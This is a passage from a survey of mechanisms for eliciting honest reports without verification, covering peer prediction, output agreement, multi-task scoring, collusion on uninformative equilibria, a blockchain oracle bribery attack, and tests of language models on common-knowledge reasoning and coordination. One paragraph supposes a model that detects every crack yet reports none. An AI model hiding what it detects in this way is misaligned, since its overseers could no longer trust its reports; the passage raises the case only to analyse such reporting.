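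Their second version replaces the later forecast with a plain report of "high" or "low". The designer moves the first forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after "high" or towards 0 after "low", and pays for the adjusted forecast by the squared-error rule. With a fraction of 0.1, a first forecast of 0.75 becomes 0.775 after "high" or 0.675 after "low". These are close to the rater's real beliefs of 0.78 and 0.66, so the rater can expect to earn more by reporting truthfully.

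If the fraction is 0.4, the choices are 0.85 and 0.45. A rater who has seen "low" believes 0.66, which is slightly closer to 0.85, and so says "high". Witkowski and Parkes state, without giving the proof, that both reports will be honest if the fraction is not 1 and is no more than twice the gap between the rater's two possible beliefs, here 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. The designer therefore has to know a minimum gap that holds for every rater, which the version with two forecasts does not require.

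| Scheme | What agents report | What they must have in common | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | a signal | the prior and how signals depend on quality, as common knowledge | the same prior and signal probabilities |
| Bayesian truth serum | an answer and a prediction of others' answers | a common prior | that there are many respondents |
| Two forecasts | a forecast before looking and one after | common knowledge that everyone is rational and thinks signals depend on quality | when each rater looks |
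| Forecast and signal | a forecast before looking and a signal after | the same as with two forecasts | when each rater looks, and a minimum effect of signals on beliefs |

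## From 2013: rewarding agreement yields common knowledge

While economists were refining these schemes, a much simpler one was already in wide use. In the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish published in 2004, two players see the same image and independently type words for it. Once both have typed the same word, they score points and move on to the next image. The game collected labels for more than a hundred million images without using forecasts, a scoring rule or a prior.

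A player who recognises a woodcock has good reason to type "bird" rather than "woodcock", because the other player may not know the species. Waggoner and Chen concluded that the game brings out what is common knowledge between the players, not everything they know.

Their result covers all output agreement mechanisms, which pay two agents more the closer their answers are. The designer announces a question, chooses a distance d between possible answers, and pays each agent h(d(a, b)), where a and b are the two answers and h is a decreasing function. For example, two people who transcribe the same recording might each earn a fixed sum minus the number of edits needed to turn one transcript into the other. For a yes-or-no question, the rule pays more for a match than for a mismatch.

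### How specific an answer is

Someone who says on 2 August that it is summer is not lying, although they could have said that it is August. To describe such answers, Waggoner and Chen define how specific a strategy is. An agent's strategy is specific to a partition if

- the partition is coarser than the agent's own, or the same;
- at every state, the agent gives the correct answer for someone who has learned only which cell of that partition holds the true state.

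A person who answers by season must therefore say "summer" on every summer day. They cannot say "summer" on 2 August and "August" on 3 August, or say "spring" on any day in August.

An agent who answers from their own partition is truthful. An agent who answers from the single-cell partition gives the answer the prior supports, whatever they have seen. The meet lies between these two partitions, and an agent who answers from it gives the answer that follows from common knowledge.

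If Ann and Ben both use the dye, the common-knowledge answer to any question about the weld is also the truthful one. If Ben uses his gauge instead, the meet has only one cell. The common-knowledge answer is then 0.60 if the designer asks for the probability of S, and "true" if the designer asks whether S is more likely true or false.

### Why common knowledge is an equilibrium

Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement has a strict equilibrium in which both agents give the common-knowledge answer. This holds for any question with exactly one correct answer for each possible belief, and for any information structure with a common prior.

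The proof starts from the fact that each agent's cell lies inside a cell of the meet, so both agents always know which cell of the meet holds the true state. The correct answer given only that knowledge is the same for both agents. If both give it, their answers match at every state and they earn the highest possible payment. Any other answer would differ from the partner's and earn strictly less.

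The words the designer collects therefore depend on who is playing. Two ornithologists who know that they are both ornithologists can type "woodcock". In the real game, a player can also type several words, so the expert can add "woodcock" to "bird" without penalty, but the players still score only for the word they both typed.

The proof uses only the fact that the answers always match, so it applies to many other equilibria. For example, Ann and Ben would also be in a strict equilibrium if they both called every weld sound.

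For some information structures, output agreement can also elicit truthful answers about something that is not common knowledge. Suppose the probabilities of the three states were 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, and the designer paid 1 for matching answers to "is S more likely true or false?" and 0 otherwise. If Ann saw a crack, she would think Ben's gauge had moved with probability 2/3, so she would do best to say "true". If Ben's gauge stayed still, he would think Ann had seen a clean weld with probability 2/3, so he would say "false". Truthful reporting would be a strict equilibrium, although S would still never be common knowledge. With the original probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, truthful reporting is not an equilibrium.

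### Reasoning from honesty to "false"

The truthful answer may not be the best reply to a truthful partner, so Ann has to work out what Ben will say, knowing that he is doing the same. Waggoner and Chen model this as a sequence of best replies that an agent works through before reporting. With the original probabilities and a payment of 1 for a match, the sequence is as follows.

1. If Ann is truthful, she says "false" at state 1 and "true" at states 2 and 3.
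2. When Ben's gauge stays still, he gives probability 0.533 to state 1, where Ann says "false", so he says "false". When it moves, he says "true". His best reply happens to be his truthful strategy.
3. When Ann sees a crack, she gives probability 0.583 to state 2, where Ben says "false", so she says "false". She also says "false" when the weld is clean.
4. Ben's best reply to an Ann who always says "false" is always to say "false" himself, and neither now has a reason to change.

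If the reasoning starts from Ben's truthful strategy instead, it begins at step 2. Ann and Ben then match and earn the full payment on every weld, although 60 per cent of the welds have cracks. At state 3 both know that there is a crack, and both deny it. Always saying "true" would pay just as well and be right more often, but this reasoning does not lead them to do so. Changing the distance or the payments won't help, because with two possible answers every output agreement rule rewards a match over a mismatch.

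The result can be much worse. Suppose there are 100 states, numbered from 0, each very slightly less likely than the one before, and the weld is sound only in state 0. As in the electronic mail game, Ann's cells are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, and Ben's are {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on. About 99 per cent of welds have cracks, and both inspectors know it in about 98 per cent of cases. But Ben says "false" in {0, 1}, so Ann says "false" in {1, 2}, so Ben says "false" in {2, 3}, and so on until both say "false" about every weld. Waggoner and Chen use a similar construction to show that no output agreement mechanism for finding the most likely value, or the median, always leads such reasoning to the common-knowledge answer.

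### Reasoning from honesty to 0.60

The same kind of reasoning leads to a different result if the designer asks for the probability of S and pays 1 minus the squared distance between the two reports. Each agent then does best by reporting what they expect the other to report, for the same reason that the squared-error rule rewards honest forecasts.

| Step | Agent | Report if the weld looks clean or the gauge stays still | Report if the dye shows a crack or the gauge moves |
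|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, truthful | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Ben | 0.467 | 1 |
| 3 | Ann | 0.467 | 0.689 |
| 4 | Ben | 0.570 | 0.689 |
| 5 | Ann | 0.570 | 0.620 |
| 6 | Ben | 0.593 | 0.620 |
| 7 | Ann | 0.593 | 0.604 |

At step 4, for example, Ben's gauge has stayed still, and he expects Ann to report 0.467 with probability 0.533 and 0.689 with probability 0.467, which averages 0.570. The gap between Ann's two possible reports shrinks to 2/9 of its previous size with each of her turns. Their average, weighted by how often she makes each, is always 0.60, because replacing a quantity with someone's expectation of it doesn't change its overall average. So both reports approach 0.60, the common-knowledge answer.

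Waggoner and Chen prove the general result with a theorem that Dov Samet published in 1998. The theorem concerns a sequence that starts with Ann's expectation of any quantity, followed by Ben's expectation of hers, Ann's expectation of that, and so on. If they have a common prior, the sequence converges at every state to the expected value of the quantity given the cell of the meet that contains the state. Each expectation averages over an agent's cell, which reduces the variation between states. In the limit, the value is constant on every cell of both agents, and therefore on every cell of the meet.

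The theorem also provides a test for a common prior, because the limit can depend on whose expectation comes first if the priors differ. For example, Ann's prior for a crack might be 0.60 and Ben's 0.30, with neither of them inspecting the weld. Reasoning that starts from Ann's honest report then ends at 0.60 for both, while reasoning that starts from Ben's ends at 0.30.

Ann and Ben's answers are now consistent with common knowledge, but a designer who already knew the prior has paid for no new information. Waggoner and Chen do not claim that people reason this way, and the number of steps people take can greatly affect what they report. Suppose both inspectors use the dye and each misreads it once in a hundred times, which is enough to leave the meet with a single cell. With unlimited steps of reasoning, their reports still converge to 0.60. But an inspector who sees a crack reports 0.95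 after three steps beyond honest reporting, and still reports 0.86 after ten.

With the same dyes, the inspectors answer a yes-or-no question honestly however long they think. An inspector who sees a crack gives probability 0.983 to the other having seen one too, so the best reply to an honest partner is "true" after seeing a crack and "false" after a clean result. Common knowledge is therefore too strict a limit for simple questions about things everyone can see almost equally well.

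### What no payment can guarantee

Waggoner and Chen show that no payment, however elaborate, can bring out more than common knowledge for every information structure.

Suppose Ann has her dye but Ben has no gauge. Ben learns nothing, so his strategy is the same at every state, even if it mixes reports at random. Ann's expected payment is therefore some number u for saying "true" and some number v for saying "false", whatever her dye shows. Honesty can't be a strict equilibrium, because u would have to be larger than v when she sees a crack and smaller than v when she does not.

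This argument works for any payment formula, any number of uninformed agents in Ben's place, and any question whose correct answer depends on what Ann observed. The meet has a single cell here, so any answer that depends on her dye is more specific than common knowledge. So no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium that is more specific than common knowledge unless it restricts the information structure. The problem arises with expert knowledge because the designer can only compare an expert's report with reports from people who can't see what the expert sees.

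Peer prediction avoids this result by assuming stochastic relevance, which fails when the partner has no gauge. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013), an earlier version of the work, instead emphasises that peer prediction needs a designer who knows the information structure. That knowledge would not help when the partner has seen nothing, because the argument above holds even if the designer knows exactly what instruments the agents have. But when stochastic relevance does hold, the designer needs that knowledge to set the payments.

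Suppose Ben has his gauge again, and the designer pays 1 for a match on "false" and w for a match on "true". Ann will report a crack honestly only if 0.417w is more than 0.583, so w must be above 1.4. Ben will say "false" when his gauge stays still only if 0.467w is less than 0.533, so w must be below 1.143. No single w works for both. But the designer can pay Ann 2 and Ben 1 for a match on "true", which makes honesty a strict equilibrium. To choose those numbers, the designer must know the prior and what each instrument detects.

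### Equilibria that reveal nothing

To find equilibria in which the designer learns nothing from the reports, Waggoner and Chen ignore the agents' signals and treat the payment rule as a game in which each agent simply picks a report. Any equilibrium of that game is also an equilibrium of the original game if the agents play it whatever signals they have seen. No agent's report then depends on their signal, so an agent's signal doesn't help them predict the others' reports.

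John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium, if players may choose at random. Every mechanism with a finite list of possible reports therefore has an uninformative equilibrium. The same is true of every mechanism whose reports come from a closed and bounded range, such as probabilities from 0 to 1, if payments vary continuously with the reports. There may be unusual exceptions, but in 2013 Waggoner and Chen knew of no published mechanism without such an equilibrium.

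In the peer prediction example from the previous section, a rater whose peer says "high" earns 0.952 for saying "high" and 0.884 for saying "low". Everybody saying "high" about every item is therefore a strict equilibrium. Honest raters earn only 0.815 on average, so raters would earn more, with less effort, by agreeing to say "high" without looking at the items.

Designers can try to make such agreements harder to reach. The ESP game pairs players at random, so the image is all they have to coordinate on. A designer can also check a few answers, or occasionally pair an agent with a trusted person who always plays the intended strategy. But if only one partner in a thousand is trusted, an agent who is paid for matching and expects the other 999 to say "false" will still say "false". The trusted partner can then only help by making the intended equilibrium easier to think of.

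### Paying for more agreement than chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, made blind agreement unprofitable by asking each agent about several tasks. In the simplest version, for yes-or-no questions, the designer pays Ann 1 if her answer about a weld matches Ben's answer about the same weld, and takes away 1 if her answer about a second weld matches his answer about a third. Agents who say "true" about everything match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

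If Ann and Ben are truthful, their answers about the same weld match with probability 0.65. Ann says "true" about 60 per cent of welds and Ben about 25 per cent, so their answers about different welds match with probability 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.45. Each earns 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 per weld on average.

Truthful reporting is now also an equilibrium. When Ann sees a crack, she gives probability 0.417 to Ben saying "true" about that weld, compared with 0.25 for a different weld. Saying "true" therefore earns her 0.167 on average, and saying "false" loses her the same amount. She still thinks Ben will probably say "false", but the designer now pays her for predicting his report better than she could from his usual habits.

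Dasgupta and Ghosh also let workers choose how much effort to put in, which determines how often they are right. They prove that full effort followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any worker more. This holds even if workers differ in ability and use different strategies for different tasks. Their proof assumes that the tasks look alike in advance and arrive in random order, and that each worker's signal is right at least half the time.

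These assumptions restrict the information structure, as Waggoner and Chen's theorem requires. If Ben had no gauge, his answers would match Ann's as often on the same weld as on different ones, and she would earn nothing on average whatever she did. The two alloy inspectors also earn nothing, because their observations are independent.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain why such schemes work. Their mechanism pays each agent according to the mutual information between its reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. An agent who lies, guesses or merges two answers into one is processing its signal, and processing cannot add information about the peer. If the designer could measure mutual information exactly, which requires infinitely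 many tasks, honesty would be a dominant strategy because it would maximise an agent's expected payment whatever the others did.

### The determinant score

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that the designer can estimate without bias from very few tasks. The designer divides the tasks into two groups and, for each group, counts how often each pair of answers occurred. For yes-or-no questions, the determinant of the counts is

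(both "true") × (both "false") − (only Ann "true") × (only Ben "true").

Each agent receives the product of the two groups' determinants. In Kong's illustration with eleven questions, the determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. Both determinants are negative because the two agents tend to disagree. Agents who reliably disagree still reveal information about each other, and multiplying the determinants makes the payment positive.

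The expected value of each determinant is a fixed multiple of the same expression with probabilities in place of counts. If Ann and Ben are truthful, that expression is 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.35 × 0 = 0.10. Suppose Ann instead says "true" with probability α when she sees a crack and β when she does not. This multiplies the expression by α − β. Her expected payment is therefore multiplied by (α − β)², which is at most 1 and equals 1 only when she is always honest or always says the opposite of what she saw. This factor does not depend on Ben's strategy, so honesty is a dominant strategy. If Ben's reports are uninformative, however, her expected payment is zero whatever her strategy.

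A question with C possible answers needs at least C tasks in each group, or 2C in total, so four welds are enough here. Honest inspectors then earn 1 if, in both groups, they agree that one weld is cracked and the other is sound, which happens with probability 0.20² = 0.04. The incentive is correct on average, but honest inspectors earn nothing 96% of the time. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes judge payment schemes partly by how much payments vary, because variability affects fairness, risk and what participants can learn from their scores. They simulate several schemes on three million peer assessments by students on the edX platform.

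| Scheme | Possible answers | Tasks per agent | Status of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 2 | at least 2 | best-paid equilibrium |
| Kong and Schoenebeck's mutual information | any number | infinitely many | dominant strategy and best-paid equilibrium |
| Kong's determinant | C | at least 2C | dominant strategy and best-paid equilibrium |

Kong's agents don't need a common prior, but they must all know that the tasks are alike. The tasks must be independent, and each agent must use the same strategy for all of them and not communicate with the others. If at least three agents give informative reports, and their signals are independent given the truth, the designer can also use the payments to rank the agents. The difference between two agents' expected payments is then proportional to the difference in how well their reports track the truth, even though the designer never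 learns the truth.

### Relabelled answers

In all of these schemes, "best-paid" allows for ties. If Ann and Ben both swap "true" and "false" in their reports, they match exactly as often and earn the same.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, show that a designer who does not know the prior cannot prevent this. Suppose inspectors in a second workshop see "true" whenever Ann and Ben would see "false", and vice versa. If they are honest, they send the same reports, with the same frequencies, as inspectors in the first workshop who swap their answers, and they have the same beliefs about each other's reports. Any payment rule that uses only the reports must therefore pay both pairs the same, and if one pair is in equilibrium, so is the other.

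The reverse is also true, so swapped answers in the second workshop earn the same as honest ones in the first. If honesty paid strictly more than swapping in the first workshop, swapping would pay strictly more than honesty in the second, so no rule can make honesty pay strictly more in both.

Kong and Schoenebeck think these relabelled equilibria are unnatural and risky, because everyone has to switch labels in the same way. The reports also keep all their information, and a designer who knows that most welds have cracks, or who cuts open a few, can tell whether the labels were switched. In the same work, Kong and Schoenebeck propose a mechanism for a single question that pays agents individually for agreement and as a group for disagreement. Colluding agents use what they know about each other's strategies to agree more, which lowers the group's payment. Among equilibria in which everyone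 uses the same strategy, honesty pays the same as the relabelled equilibria and strictly more than all the others.

A more serious problem arises when agents can observe something the designer did not ask about. Kong mentions participants who agree to answer by the first letter of the question without reading it. Suppose Ann and Ben say "true" whenever the weld's serial number is even, as it is for half the welds. Their answers always match on the same weld and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.20 for honesty. Under Kong's rule, the expression in the determinant rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The theorems rule this out by assuming that an agent's report on a task depends only on its signal about that task. Once the state space includes the serial number, whether it is even is common knowledge, so agents can easily agree on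 it.

### People in the laboratory

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment with a peer prediction mechanism, in *Trick or Treat*. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a repeated game with several others in real time. The researchers used a hidden Markov model to estimate players' strategies from their actions and to detect when those strategies changed. They found that players coordinated on uninformative equilibria.

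This need not conflict with the truth-serum experiments, in which people made fewer false claims. Repeated play among the same people gives them a chance to find a joint strategy. In their recognition experiment, Weaver and Prelec scored each participant against answers from earlier sessions, so participants could not gain by settling on such a strategy.

Peer prediction has also had some success in less controlled conditions. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) compared it with prediction markets on a platform for online polls and found similar performance. They point out that peer prediction suits a much wider range of questions, since a market needs an outcome to settle its bets. But when a question has an outcome, participants can usually look for the same public evidence, which makes honest agreement easier than it would be for private observations.

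### Voting on facts for a blockchain

Programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement, may need the result of an election to pay out a bet. Services called oracles supply such facts. In 2014 Vitalik Buterin proposed SchellingCoin, an oracle named after Thomas Schelling, in which people vote on the answer and earn a reward for agreeing with most of the others. This is output agreement with many players. It suits questions whose answers everyone can look up, because the true answer is then common knowledge, or close to it.

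Everyone voting for a false answer is also an equilibrium. In 2015, Buterin described how an attacker could push voters into this equilibrium without paying anything. Suppose the correct answer is "true" and each voter in the majority earns P. The attacker promises to pay P plus a small bonus, ε, to anyone who votes "false" and ends up in the minority.

| | Most others vote "true" | Most others vote "false" |
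|---|---|---|
| Vote "true" | P | 0 |
| Vote "false" | P + ε | P |

If voters believe the promise, voting "false" pays each of them more whatever the others do. But if they all vote "false", none of them is in the minority, so the attacker owes nothing and the oracle pays them for the false answer.

*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) proposes three mechanisms that rely on repetition instead. The people who ask questions pay the reporters a fee and can punish anyone who reported falsely in later rounds. If an economic condition holds, reporters do best to tell the truth, even when they can act together to make the oracle give a false answer. This requires the people who ask to find out afterwards which reports were false, so the mechanisms do not help with reports that nobody can check.

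## From 2013: ascribing knowledge to learned agents

All the payment schemes so far reward an agent for reporting its signal, which is a cell of a partition that someone has specified. A learned agent's behaviour comes from training, and nobody specifies a partition for it. If the agent is trained in a simulator, though, the analyst can derive a partition from the program. The states are the simulator's possible histories, and an agent's local state is its observations so far, as for the machines in a network.

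### Agents in a simulator

In 2013 Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis used this structure to plan for a team whose members observe different things. In their common-information approach, they split each member's observations into a part that everybody has and a private remainder, and imagine a coordinator that sees only the shared part. The coordinator doesn't know what Ann's dye shows, so instead of telling her whether to repair the weld, it gives her a prescription, which is a rule with an action for each private observation she might have. Every member has the shared information, so each can work out the coordinator's choice alone, and the team doesn't need a real coordinator. This turns the team's problem into one for a single decision-maker with incomplete information, which standard methods can solve.

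Suppose Ann and Ben want the largest total payoff in the earlier repair game, where each earns 1 if they repair a cracked weld together and anyone who makes a futile repair loses 2. Ann's dye and Ben's gauge each have two possible results, and each person has two actions, so each has four possible prescriptions and there are 16 pairs. In the best pair, Ann repairs when she sees a crack and Ben always repairs, for an average total of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. If a lamp shows the dye's result to both of them, they can both repair exactly when there is a crack, and the average total rises to 1.2.

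The number of prescriptions grows quickly with the number of possible readings. With ten readings instead of two, each inspector has 1,024 prescriptions, and the coordinator has to compare more than a million pairs.

Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues replaced this search with training in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Some of their agents were units in the computer game StarCraft II, which see everything within a certain distance. If two units see each other and know each other's range, both can tell whenever an object lies within both ranges. By the induction rule, the object's position is then common knowledge between them. A joint policy for the pair takes only this common knowledge as input. It either picks an action for both units or leaves each to act on its own observations.

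The second option matters when common knowledge is only sometimes available. If the lamp works for half of the welds, and both inspectors can see whether it is working, they can follow the lamp when it is on and their private prescriptions when it is off. They then average 0.8, compared with 0.6 if they followed the lamp when it was on and did nothing when it was off. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues varied how often the payoffs of a one-round game were common knowledge, and their method nearly always did better than agents who learned separately or who acted on common knowledge alone.

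Both approaches assume that the agents know each other's policies and what they can all see. Agents that train together meet this assumption, but they may also learn conventions that other agents don't understand. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own, agents trained with one method scored about 24 out of 25 points with partners from their own training run. With partners from another run of the same method, they scored about 2.5.

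Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed other-play in 2020 as a remedy. During training, the agent's partner sees the game under a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as swapping two card colours, so conventions based on labels stop working. In their example, two players choose from ten levers and earn money only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together may settle on one of the nine, but a stranger cannot know which. Two strangers who each choose among the nine at random match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average, so they do better with the lever that pays 0.9. In Hanabi, other-play combined with an extra training task raised the score of separately trained agents playing together to about 22.

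Off-belief learning, which Hu and other colleagues published in 2021, also limits what an agent can infer from its partner's moves. The agent interprets earlier moves as if they came from a fixed policy, such as random play. If Ann taps her helmet, Ben learns nothing from it, even if she always does so when she finds a crack. He can still use the content of a hint if the rules of the game guarantee that it is true. Repeating the procedure with the newly trained policy in place of the random one brings conventions back one layer at a time, and separate training runs tend to arrive at the same conventions.

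### Three substitutes for a partition

A language model learns from text about every sort of situation, and nobody has listed those situations, so an analyst who wants to say what the model knows needs some other way to define the model's cells.

One option is to define the partition by the model's input, so that two situations share a cell if the model receives exactly the same text in both. This gives a partition, but the analyst still has to decide which situations could have produced the text. If somebody might type "the dye shows a crack" about a sound weld, a model that reads those words does not know that there is a crack. Under this definition, the model also knows every logical consequence of what it has read, which is logical omniscience again. Since an epistemic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, any model given such a puzzle would know the answer.

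An analyst could instead group inputs by behaviour, putting two in the same cell if the model answers them alike. A language model hardly ever gives its possible answers exactly the same probabilities on two different inputs, so "alike" has to mean "within some tolerance". Suppose an inspector's note describes the dye mark as faint, plain or bright, and the model assigns "crack" a probability of 0.50, 0.58 or 0.66 respectively. With a tolerance of 0.10, faint and plain count as alike, and so do plain and bright, but faint and bright do not. Because cells cannot overlap, no partition can put all the alike pairs together while keeping faint and bright apart.

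Merging every chain of similar inputs, as one does to find the meet, puts all the inputs in one cell if the model's probabilities fill the range from 0 to 1 without large gaps. Fixed intervals do give a partition, but the boundaries are arbitrary, and one at 0.55 separates 0.549 from 0.551. Keeping the overlapping sets breaks the rule that agents know what they know, as happened with Clarisse and her rectangles. When the mark is faint, the model counts as knowing that the mark is not bright, but not as knowing that it knows this.

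Inferring an agent's knowledge from its behaviour has a worse fault for anyone who wants honest reports. To judge whether a report is truthful, we compare it with the agent's cell, so the cell has to be independent of the report. Suppose a model detects every crack but reports "no crack" for every weld. Judged by its answers, it has a single cell and cannot tell cracked welds from sound ones. A model that really cannot tell them apart might give the same answers.

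The remaining candidate is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Identical texts produce identical activations, apart from rounding, so this partition cannot be finer than the one based on input. In practice it is hardly any coarser, because nearly any change to a text, even an extra space before a full stop, alters some of the numbers and so puts the text in a different cell. An analyst who partitions by activations therefore still treats the model as a perfect logician, as with the partition by input.

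### Belief states in activations

A coarser description of the activations might avoid this. Adam Shai and colleagues looked for one in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict strings of symbols from generators with a few hidden states. An observer who knows the generator can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of its hidden states after every symbol. With three hidden states, these probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Ben's posterior after a still gauge, (0.533, 0.467, 0), is a point on one edge. For one of their generators, the points reachable after different strings form a fractal.

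The researchers then fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the points that Bayes' rule gives, and the fractal appeared in the fitted points. For another generator, the activations also distinguished belief states that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, so the network had kept information that is useful only for predicting later symbols.

Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) later found that the network's architecture constrains how it updates these beliefs, so its intermediate layers only approximate the Bayesian belief. Wentao Zhu and colleagues, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), tested whether language models also track other people's beliefs, using short stories in which a character may have missed an event. From the models' activations, they could read off whether a statement was true and whether the character believed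 it. Changing the activations along the directions they had found also changed the models' answers to questions about beliefs, which suggests that the models use this information.

This comes closer to a partition than the other proposals, because inputs that lead to the same belief state could share a cell. But Shai and colleagues could fit their map only because they had built the generator and could calculate the correct belief after every string, which nobody can do for ordinary text. The fitted points also only approximate the correct ones, so the analyst again needs a tolerance. A story character's belief is just one level of "knows that", and common knowledge requires every level. No published probe recovers a partition from which one could compute a meet.

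### Epistemic puzzles with a familiar solution

Even without a partition, researchers can put models in situations with a known right answer. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models 1,400 variants of the muddy children puzzle, each with ten agents. Some variants used a classic story, such as the children or the islanders with blue eyes, and others used a new one, such as gymnasts who find out which of the others have reached a final. In half of the puzzles every agent sees all the others, and in the rest each sees a random selection. The model plays one agent. It is given the announcement, what its agent can see and everyone's earlier answers, and then answers whether its agent has the property in question.

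When every child can see all the others, a simple formula solves the puzzle. If k children are muddy and the father has said that at least q are, the muddy children know they are muddy at request k − q + 1, and the clean children know they are clean one request later. A model that has learned this pattern can answer without working out what anyone knows.

The formula fails when each child sees only some of the others. Suppose a, b and c stand in a ring, where a sees only b, b sees only c, and c sees only a. Children a and b are muddy, and the father says that at least two are. The formula implies that a and b both know they are muddy at the first request, but only b does, because b sees that c is clean. Child a sees mud on b and cannot tell whether the other muddy child is a or c. When b steps forward, a can work out that b saw a clean face, so c is clean and a is muddy.

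Gabay and colleagues computed each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, separately for "yes" and "no" answers, and averaged the two. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.5.

| Model | Classic story, full view | New story, full view | Classic story, partial view | New story, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
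| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

When everybody could see everybody else, changing the story made almost no difference, so the models had not just memorised the version about children. Changing who could see whom made a large difference. Scores well below 0.5 are possible because the models could also answer "I don't know", which was always wrong in the tested round. GPT-5 did worse under partial views with the classic stories than with the new ones, perhaps because a familiar story led it to give the familiar solution.

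Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46 and 52 per cent on the muddy children with full views, no better than chance, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, and only the first line counted. A model that did no reasoning before it began to write would have had to guess, which may explain these scores better than a lack of ability. Newer models have since appeared.

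Of the 2026 tests, this one most directly tests reasoning from a public announcement through several levels of knowledge. But each model worked alone on a written transcript in which the other agents had already reasoned perfectly, so the test doesn't show whether several models could produce such a transcript together.

### Choosing the same word

In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues tested whether two models can choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one suits both less strongly, and one is a common word that suits neither. For a welder and a sailor, the words might be "torch", "anchor", "hull" and "bread". The researchers varied what each player knew about the other, and told both players who knew what.

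| Who knows what | Expected word | What is common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Both know both professions | "hull" | both professions |
| The welder knows both, the sailor only their own | "anchor" | the sailor's profession |
| Each knows only their own | "bread" | neither profession |

In each case the expected word is the one that common knowledge supports. The welder in the second case has to ignore "torch", just as an expert in the ESP game has to ignore the name of the species.

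Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly all games where both professions were known or only one was private. Most of the others chose it in fewer than half of the games where both were known, and in about 20 to 30 per cent of those where one was private. Players who choose at random would both pick the expected word in about 6 per cent of games. When both professions were private, most models succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent of games if the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and almost never without that advice. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without it. The typical mistake was to choose the word for one's own profession, as if the other player could see that profession.

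The game tests whether a model can separate what it knows from what is common knowledge, but it also depends on salience, because both players must find "bread" the obvious neutral choice. The expected word is open to argument, since two players who both choose "torch" also win. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word lists, judged the other models' reasoning and came first, so its lead needs an independent check.

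In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared models with people, using questions that about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. Participants either just picked an answer, guessed what somebody else would pick, or tried to match another person. The measure is the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer. If 30 of 50 people choose one answer and 20 choose another, this probability is (30 × 29 + 20 × 19) / (50 × 49), or 0.51.

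When asked only to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. That agreement cannot come from reasoning about another player, since the question did not mention one. Shared training is a more likely cause, and Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed more than mixed groups. When the task was to match, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose the central option while people also used other cues.

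A larger reasoning budget did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans brought the models up to human performance or above it. The test therefore mostly measures salience, meaning whether the same answers stand out to models and people. The main comparison used seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, so it may understate what newer systems can do.

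*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), by Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, studied shared training directly. Thirteen models played one-round games against copies of themselves and were told nothing about the other players except that they ran the same model. The researchers rotated the labels of the actions so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination. On their scale, 0 is the lowest-paying equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. Most open-weight models did well only in some of the games that reward similar choices.

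In a game that rewards players for choosing differently, several open-weight models scored below −0.5. If two copies follow the same rule, nothing distinguishes them, and each chooses one of two actions with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. This probability falls as their choices become more predictable, so the similarity that helps them match makes it harder for them to take different roles. In games with four to six players and three actions, nearly every tested model did worse than equilibrium play in nearly every kind of game. The researchers did not run the two strongest models on these larger games because of the cost.

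A copy in these games can predict its partner by working out what it would do itself. The prediction doesn't require a chain of "I know that you know", and it can succeed even if neither copy has considered what the other knows. This method is much less reliable between different models, or between a model and a person.

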